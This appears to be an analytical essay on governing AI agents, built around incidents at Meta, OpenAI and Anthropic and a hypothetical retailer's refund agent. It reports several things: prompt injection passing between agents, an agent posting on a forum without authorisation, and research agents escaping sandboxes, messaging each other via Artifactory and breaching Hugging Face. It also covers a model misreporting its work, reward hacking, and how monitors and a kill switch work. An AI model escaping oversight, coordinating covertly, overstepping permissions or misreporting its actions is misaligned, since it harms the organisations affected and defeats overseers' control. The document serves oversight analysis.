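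All three designs comply, but they make different products. The first mail assistant is useless for messages from strangers, and the second is useless for real mail. The third does the most but also interrupts the user the most. For the refund agent, the third design brings back the problem of paying people to approve 50,000 actions a day, so the team might choose the menu and send unusual complaints to staff. The product team should make this choice because it knows how many customers have complaints that no menu covers. The central safety team only needs to check that the agent lacks one of the three properties.

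An agent can also change its combination during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It may still carry an attacker's instructions, but it cannot send anything out.

### What the rule leaves open

Meta does not assign anyone to decide what counts as trusted. Email-Bot's first design trusts close friends, but an attacker can take over a friend's account, and a friend can unknowingly forward a message with hidden instructions. Another of Meta's examples, an agent that writes code inside a company, filters its data by author, and people can mark a blocked source as safe. Whoever marks sources as safe controls whether the agent complies. If the product team does this, it has the same incentive as the team that fills in the questionnaire.

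An agent with only two of the properties can also do serious harm. The coding agent has access to production systems and can change them, so it could comply fully with the rule and still delete a database by mistake. Meta says that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements older principles such as giving each program the least access it needs. Even so, the rule's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

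Supervision also has limits. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that asking for confirmation shifts the burden to the user, and the tests of Claude Code's permission prompts suggest that users handle it badly. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that human approval does not suit agents that run in the background. It is studying whether other AI systems could supervise agents instead.

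For a company with 40 agent products, the rule's most important limit is that it applies to one session at a time. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and writes a summary on an internal ticket (A and B). A second agent reads internal tickets, which its team treats as trusted, and issues refunds (B and C). Each team can show that its agent complies, but together the two agents have all three properties. A customer can put instructions in an email, the first agent can copy them into the summary, and the second can act on them.

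Meta's rule aims to stop an attack from getting all the way from A to C, so its reasoning covers this case even though its test does not. The retailer could require all text to keep a label showing its source, so that a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted. The second agent would then have to treat the ticket as property A. That requirement belongs in the safety floor because neither team can enforce it alone. Meta makes a related suggestion for the Model Context Protocol, that tools declare which of the three properties they involve so that software could refuse a forbidden combination or ask for approval.

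### The agent that answered a colleague's question

In March 2026 an agent inside Meta helped expose sensitive data, although no attacker was involved. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, citing The Information, the agent then posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. The answer was wrong, and after an employee followed it, engineers could for about two hours see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level.

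Meta confirmed the leak to The Guardian (2026) and said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given bad advice. The claim that the agent posted without permission comes from The Information's reporting.

Nobody has reported any hostile input, so the agent probably had at most two of the three properties, and the Rule of Two would have let it run. The incident instead tested the decision right over action semantics, which covers who decides what it means for this agent to post on a forum and what permission that needs. People with access to production systems act on what they read on an engineering forum, and deleting a post does not undo what they did, so posting there is a more serious action than it looks. The engineer had asked for an analysis, and the tool apparently allowed the agent to publish one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes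 the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

The team that owned the agent could have required the engineer to approve each post. The engineer might still have missed the error, since the colleague who followed the advice missed it too. Meta's remark about human error therefore suggests a second control, applied to the change itself rather than to the advice. A safety floor could require a second check before anyone widens access to user data, whether the idea came from an agent or a colleague. The FTC order already requires Meta to let only employees with a business need access stored user data, though no one has reported whether the exposed data fell under that clause.

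## OpenAI: who could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About eight weeks before OpenAI shut the tests down, one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. During those weeks, staff looked into an alert and let a test continue, then took a compromised service offline and restarted the tests two days later. Meta's forum incident was over in about two hours and offers little evidence about how people decide to stop an agent. People at OpenAI made several such decisions, and most of them went wrong.

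The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published in August. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked its key findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved. The report is still OpenAI's account of its own staff, and the company says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. The agents ran in research systems without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, and OpenAI says that customers' data and products were unaffected. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a refund agent would misbehave, but better evidence of what a company's staff might do once an agent has misbehaved.

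### Two warnings in five weeks

OpenAI's research agents work in sandboxes, isolated environments with little or no internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal service that holds copies of software packages. Many of the agents used the same credential. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they began using Artifactory as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

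By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it had the power to stop anything. The shared credential stayed in use until July.

The second warning did reach people whose job was to respond. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports for a way in. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

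That advice has some merit. The agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. A responder looking for intruders could therefore see a port sweep as part of the test. But permission to attack a test's target does not extend to the service that supplies the test's software. As with Meta's forum post, the staff had to judge what an action meant, and the people who ran the test could probably do that better than whoever was on call.

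Knowing the test would also have helped because its creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. An agent with an impossible task and a lot of time has good reason to look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes checking for impossible tasks only as part of its investigation after the breach.

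It is also unclear whose decision it was. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that somebody else could have overruled them, but OpenAI does not say who received the advice. The run continued for another week, during which the agents used their administrator rights to run their own programs on Artifactory. Late on July 4 they overloaded the service, and the resulting outage was the first thing to interrupt them.

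### The restart on July 7

On July 5, responders investigating the outage found that agents had taken over Artifactory. The responders took it offline the same day, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the requests agents could make. A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. They then exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

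OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, or whether anyone had to. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were communicating. Responders had found the message board on June 27, ten days before the restart, but the information had not reached the leaders who most needed it.

Without knowing that agents were passing each other ways around the controls, the leaders could reasonably see the incident as a software flaw that engineers had now fixed. That knowledge would have given them reason to expect the agents to find another way around. OpenAI's records also show a small sign of this before the tests resumed, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed on July 6. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time.

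The person who approved the restart could have required the tests to run without Artifactory, even without knowing about the flaw in it. It would be unfair to expect them to know about the flaw, since even Artifactory's maker had not found it. OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment after the breach.

The retailer could face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its refund agent has been paying some customers twice, and the payments team fixes the code that let the second payment through. The team can confirm that the fix works but may not know why the agent requested a second payment. If the agent was following instructions hidden in customers' emails, it will probably try something else once it is running again. Whoever has the authority to restart it needs to know both whether the fix works and why the agent requested the second payment.

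### Nine days to stop everything

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI did not notice. It already used AI models to monitor some agents for *misalignment* (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) but had not switched these monitors on for the cybersecurity tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in Spanish.

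Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents inside the company's systems. This activity was not part of the breach, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. By July 20 OpenAI had concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents.

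For eleven days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents had escaped, so it made little difference who there had the right to stop them. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but could only defend its own systems.

After OpenAI learned of the break-in, nine days passed between its first shutdowns and its last, even though executives received regular reports and teams from across the company were involved. On July 20 it ended the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models most involved. On July 25 OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff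 had not found earlier.

OpenAI was more careful about restarting this time. In a separate post, it said that it had paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each run to decide which could safely resume, and some needed changes first. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has been very costly and has greatly delayed its research, which helps explain why staff might hesitate to stop a run on weak evidence.

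### Pause unless someone can show the alert is false

OpenAI's August report also sets out new rules for research agents. AI monitors examine the agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page people at any hour who may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

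In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas the new rule pauses a run unless somebody can show that the alert is safe to ignore. The evidence will often be unclear half an hour into an investigation, so this default decides many cases. It also means that the on-call engineer no longer has to prove that an agent is dangerous before interrupting a senior colleague's experiment.

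Whether the rule would have stopped the June run depends on what counts as a false alert. The monitoring tool correctly detected agents sweeping ports, but the responders could still have called the alert false because the activity turned out to be a test, not an intruder. To address this, OpenAI was working on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, ranked by severity. The list was to include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which would have applied in June. Several parts of the plan were unfinished in August.

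| Measure for research agents | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity | A target |
| Page people at any hour for the most severe alerts, and let them end experiments | In use |
| Pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of the teams paged |
| End a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
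| Find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent or task | In development |
| List the behaviours that staff must escalate | In development |
| Clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve restoration | Planned |

The last row shows that OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it, so it probably did not have clear answers in June and July, when its staff needed them.

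The fourth row also shows a limit of the pause rule, which works only if someone responds to the alert. On September 2, OpenAI told 31 members of Congress that it was building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). In the meantime, people had half an hour to verify an alert.

The rule also involves three teams, including the research team, which wants its experiment to finish. OpenAI does not say what happens if the researchers are sure that an alert is false and the security engineers are not. If "conclusively" is read strictly, one team's doubt is enough for a pause. But OpenAI only *expects* the teams to pause, and the other teams may defer to a confident researcher.

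The retailer could copy the default, but it would need a faster response. With thirty minutes to notify people and another thirty to investigate, the rules would let an agent run for an hour. That might have been soon enough in July, when more than a day passed between the agents' escape and the breach. But a refund agent that makes 50,000 refunds a day would make about 2,100 in that hour, so the payment service would need to stop unusual refunds automatically and let people investigate afterwards.

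False alarms are also a problem. If the retailer spent half an hour on each of the 8,000 false alarms a day estimated earlier, it would need 4,000 hours of staff time a day. A rule like OpenAI's is practical only for alerts that are severe and rare.

### September: an alert in 15 minutes

In September a model in training got out of its isolated environment by exploiting a fault in the setup of DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. It contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (in Russian). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says that the new monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a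 form of training by trial and reward, for its most advanced models. It resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet. Fifteen minutes is a large improvement, though it is a single case and the figures come from OpenAI.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to the same incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new case would be, and the September incident is better evidence.

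Neither result tests what went wrong in June. The responders made a poor decision then, even though the alert came within a day of the agents' taking over Artifactory and they understood much of what they saw. To judge whether such decisions have improved, outsiders would need to know how long staff took to stop the September run after they began their review, and who gave the order.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the monitoring as a series of layers. According to Diario TI, classifiers that need little computing power first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can go through the full history. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares that history with network logs before alerting a person. The first layer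 also passes on a random 5% of the activity it did not flag, because OpenAI is not yet sure that the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The retailer could likewise sample the 99.9% of actions that its reviewers never see, since a random sample is the simplest way to find out what a selection rule is missing.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. The most urgent alerts go to both the security team and the team training the model. A finding should therefore be less likely to stay with one group, as the finding about the message board did.

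### How Control Room stops a job

Faster alerts would not by themselves have shortened the nine days that OpenAI spent on shutdowns in July. On November 9 the company announced a system for that problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the work of AI models across its research infrastructure and can stop their output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

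1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test or a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives an ID, which links the job to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with that ID to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
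4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an instruction to Control Room, which marks the ID as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and can still ask for output, but the engine now refuses.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own job code and change it often, while the engines are fewer and more uniform. The retailer would enforce its refund limit in the payment service for much the same reason. A research team cannot weaken the stop by writing careless code, and an agent that took over its own job's code would still need permission from Control Room to continue.

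A stop takes up to 35 seconds to work. The system handles so many requests that it briefly stores permissions, and a job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In 35 seconds, the retailer's refund agent would issue about 20 refunds, and the retailer's 40 products together would take about 800 actions.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, 18 minutes passed before a person began to review the alert. Shortening that delay by one minute would improve safety more than eliminating the 35 seconds.

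If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers, a design called *fail-closed*. In November, according to The Insider, this design already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, because a central stop cannot reach a model that never requests permission. In July, OpenAI did not find the last version of its research models until the 29th.

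Failing closed is easier to accept in research than in retail. Researchers lose hours of work if OpenAI's service goes down, but if the retailer ran all 40 products through a similar service, an outage could leave customers with cancelled orders and no refunds. The retailer might prefer to block only the tools that move money or change accounts during an outage, and let its agents keep answering questions.

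Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already done. In July the agents left programs running on Hugging Face's servers. At OpenAI, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them on July 19 to regain administrator rights over Artifactory. Control Room could have stopped the first agents from issuing new commands, but somebody would still have had to find and remove the programs and keys.

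### Who may give the order

Accounts of Control Room give more detail on how a stop works than on who may order one. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* says that researchers can pause or end jobs, and that a monitoring system may stop one, depending on the details and severity of what it detects. Software can therefore stop a job without waiting for a person, which partly provides the automatic shutdown that OpenAI was still building in September.

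It is less clear whether any researcher may stop a colleague's job or only their own, and whether the colleague may restart it. A mistaken stop wastes some hours of computing, while a mistaken restart, like the one on July 7, can let a breach happen, so OpenAI would have good reason to let many people stop a job but few restart it. As of August, it had not yet clarified who approves restoration.

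OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, and it has not published independent tests of the system, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The false alarms matter because researchers who lose work to them will press for looser monitoring. If OpenAI has hardly used the system, nobody can be sure how it performs when several jobs go wrong at once.

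### Agents that customers run

Control Room covers only research work. OpenAI runs models for customers on separate, more centralised systems, which according to Raj already had ways to take a model out of service. Customers also get safeguards that the July agents lacked. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, a reviewing model offered with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it checked.

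A company that builds its own agents on OpenAI's models gets less uniform protection. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, automatic stopping depends on how the company's software sends its requests. With the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, OpenAI's system can block an agent partway through a conversation if the software uses certain features that let OpenAI recognise the conversation as it continues. Without those features, OpenAI monitors the requests and can send the company alerts, but does not stop the conversation automatically. This monitoring does not cover requests sent through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply.

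If the retailer built its refund agent on these models, an engineer might choose Chat Completions because the team's older software already used it. The agent would work just as well, and the engineer might never learn that OpenAI could not stop its requests. The retailer's safety floor could require every agent that moves money to use the form of request that OpenAI can stop. But OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. OpenAI's monitoring also cannot detect that a particular $80 refund is the second one on the same coat, so the retailer would still need its own way to stop the agent.

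## OpenAI: who sets safety requirements and who accepts the risk

During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff had to decide at short notice whether to stop an experiment. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a more formal procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A group of advisers makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The procedure mainly covers models, so it gives little guidance on products such as a refund agent.

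### Who can overrule whom

The framework deals with *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

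The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence before a release. One report covers what the model can do, and another covers the safeguards and the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear.

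The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release and accepts the residual risk. The safety advisory group cannot block a release, and the framework says it cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It might therefore not reappoint a member who argued against too many launches.

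Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee's consent before a release, so the directors have to learn of a bad decision in time to reverse it. According to Hagey's account, OpenAI's directors did not hear about the India test from Altman.

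This arrangement makes one person clearly accountable for the risk, which Meta's questionnaire does not. But the framework sets no limits on whom the chief executive may designate. If the retailer copied the rule for its 40 products, its chief executive would soon delegate most of the decisions, perhaps to the head of the division that wanted to launch the product.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but the framework sets no end date for the lower requirements, whereas the retailer's exception for the warehouse fire ended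 after 72 hours.

### Writing the rule while judging the model

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California and EU law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's residual risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Senior safety, security and legal officers and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the document. It refers back to the 2025 framework for release decisions, so the advisers gained no veto.

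The 2025 framework soon fell behind OpenAI's models. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical and would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal, the company said it was rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI released Astra that month and does not seem to have published a rewritten framework yet.

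OpenAI did slow down in the meantime. In August it said that many of its Astra and cybersecurity workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Still, the company was deciding what to require of a Critical model at the same time as it was deciding whether Astra was ready. This is like the retailer setting its refund limit in the week of the launch, when everyone involved would know which limits the agent could meet.

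### Safety staff inside research, or outside it

OpenAI also changed who is in charge of safety. Chen (2026) reported on July 11, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) identifies the outgoing head as Johannes Heidecke. At the time, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out, so the change was not a response to the incident.

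In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Constantin objected that no single team could now see all the risks together. OpenAI replied that the leaders of these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It is unclear whether she reports to the executive who also runs research.

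The June alert is an argument for putting safety staff inside research teams, since a specialist who knew the test might have judged the alert better than the on-call responders did. Specialists who join early can also change how a model is trained, while a reviewer who sees the model just before launch can do little more than approve or refuse it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which working closely with a model helped. Staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and restored limited access. A separate reviewer who relied on the existing tests would probably have approved the model.

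The argument for independence is that people can see a problem without having the power to fix it. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the models went rogue. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. *The New York Times* saw messages describing the employees' concerns, but the claim that OpenAI added no protections comes from the employees. Moving more safety staff into research would not have helped, because the employees already knew about the problem. They needed the power to delay a test, or a manager who had that power and was not also responsible for meeting the release date.

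Independence also depends on who can dismiss the safety staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group that the firings had left colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

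Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but OpenAI could reduce suspicion in future cases. Meta needs the agreement of independent directors to remove its privacy compliance officers, and OpenAI could give its board committee a similar say over removing the head of safety. Specialists could then work inside the research teams and report to someone the head of research could not remove.

A better reporting line might achieve little in a company that is always rushing toward the next launch. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, makes roughly this argument in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants AI companies to consider their culture as well as specific rules, and to plan for human error as nuclear plants do. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

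### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration for now. The guidelines apply to training, not to customer products. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (in Chinese), sets out the main steps:

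1. The team responsible for the run makes the case that it is safe. Its evidence covers how the training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how well the sandbox holds up when testers attack it, and whether the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
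3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new finding undermines the case, such as a flaw in the sandbox, OpenAI immediately starts a plan to pause every run affected.

The head of safety therefore has more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. Research leaders hold some of the other vetoes, but they cannot outvote the head of safety because one veto is enough to stop a run. It is less clear whether a veto would stand if the chief executive disagreed, or whether a head of safety who reported to the head of research would feel free to use it.

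According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (in Chinese), the guidelines also make the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. That addresses Krieger's complaint that teams at Meta earned credit mainly for launching. But it also gives leaders a reason to play down incidents, so the dissent and outside checks are still important.

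A case seems to lapse when the facts change rather than on a fixed date, so somebody has to notice the change. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks after OpenAI resumed training on October 1, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. OpenAI may have fixed them by then, or they may not have affected any current run. If one did undermine an approved case, the guidelines called for a pause, and it would be useful to know whether OpenAI paused.

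In November OpenAI signed agreements that will give METR and three other outside assessors access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The reported terms let the assessors investigate and publish, but do not mention a power to stop a run.

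### A review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

Each review has to consider new evidence because the protections change. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees use the model, they can connect it to the internet, the company's chat system and its code, so the model's own behaviour matters more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, uses a definition in which a safety case covers a system only in a given context. A safety case that relies on a sandbox therefore gives very little evidence that a model is safe when it can read an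 employee's messages.

OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" suggests that some models could move from research to internal use without the group seeing them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Jain. Jain said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

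Both faults would matter at the retailer. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The refund agent decides the parcel is lost, refunds $80 without asking anyone, and reports that it only looked up the order.

The decision is good evidence that a safety concern can stop a release at OpenAI. But thezvi thought it also put OpenAI at a disadvantage by leaving Anthropic with the stronger model. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed that every lab should have to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models cross a set capability threshold, so that careful companies would not fall behind. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this.

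The decision is weaker evidence that a requirement would hold against a chief executive who wanted to launch. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is both risky and a bad product, and OpenAI still had a new model to sell because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. It is also unclear who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation.

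It is also unclear which requirement the model failed. Deception and overstepping are not among the three capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so OpenAI may have applied a simpler rule that a new model should not behave worse than the old one. The retailer could use the same rule whenever it changes the model behind its refund agent, if it has kept the old model's test results.

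### Models and the products built on them

The Preparedness Framework covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant new features that make an earlier risk assessment out of date, but only if the release could plausibly reach one of the capability thresholds. Giving an existing agent a tool for issuing refunds would not bring it near any of those thresholds.

The two kinds of risk differ greatly in financial scale. At 50,000 refunds a day and $80 each, the retailer's agent pays out $4 million a day. If every refund were wrong, losses would reach the Frontier Governance Framework's $1 billion in 250 days. Reaching $200 billion, a low reading of the Preparedness Framework's "hundreds of billions", would take about 137 years.

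OpenAI says that its wider safety work also covers many smaller harms, and its incident response teams can act to contain them. But neither framework names who decides what an agent product such as Codex may do without asking, who may grant its team an exception, or who may take it offline. OpenAI may well have internal rules for these decisions. Another company can learn much more from the published rules about approving a model than about running 40 products built on one.

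If the retailer builds its refund agent on Astra, OpenAI's chief executive or a designate has accepted the remaining risk that someone will use the model for a major cyberattack. Nobody at OpenAI has accepted the risk that the agent will refund the same coat twice, so the retailer has to decide who in its own company can accept it.

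## Anthropic: team-owned training environments under central rules

A training environment is a practice task that a model attempts and software scores. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each environment at Anthropic has an owner, but Claude learns from all of them together, so one badly designed task can give it a habit that shows up in unrelated work. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and brought them under one specification.

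Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the freeze and several later pauses, which followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It is the company's own account and covers training and testing, not customer products. The retailer has a similar problem, though, because its 40 agents have separate owners but share one payment service.

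### More environments than anyone could check

If the retailer trained its refund agent on practice complaints and gave it a point whenever the customer stopped complaining, the model would soon learn to refund everybody. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the score without doing the job. Anthropic caught a case in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding too many caveats because one environment rewarded honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

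By then, software checked every environment before and during training, and people decided what to do about anything it flagged. In spring the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking. It traced the fault to the code the environments ran on, so individual owners probably could not have fixed it.

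During the freeze, central teams rebuilt the code and the review process while owners tested and repaired their own environments. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to be certified again before it could enter another training run.

A freeze holds up good changes along with bad ones. But it stopped the backlog from growing while the reviewers caught up, and it gave owners time for repairs they might otherwise have put off. The 10% suggests that the earlier checks had missed a lot, because these environments were already in use.

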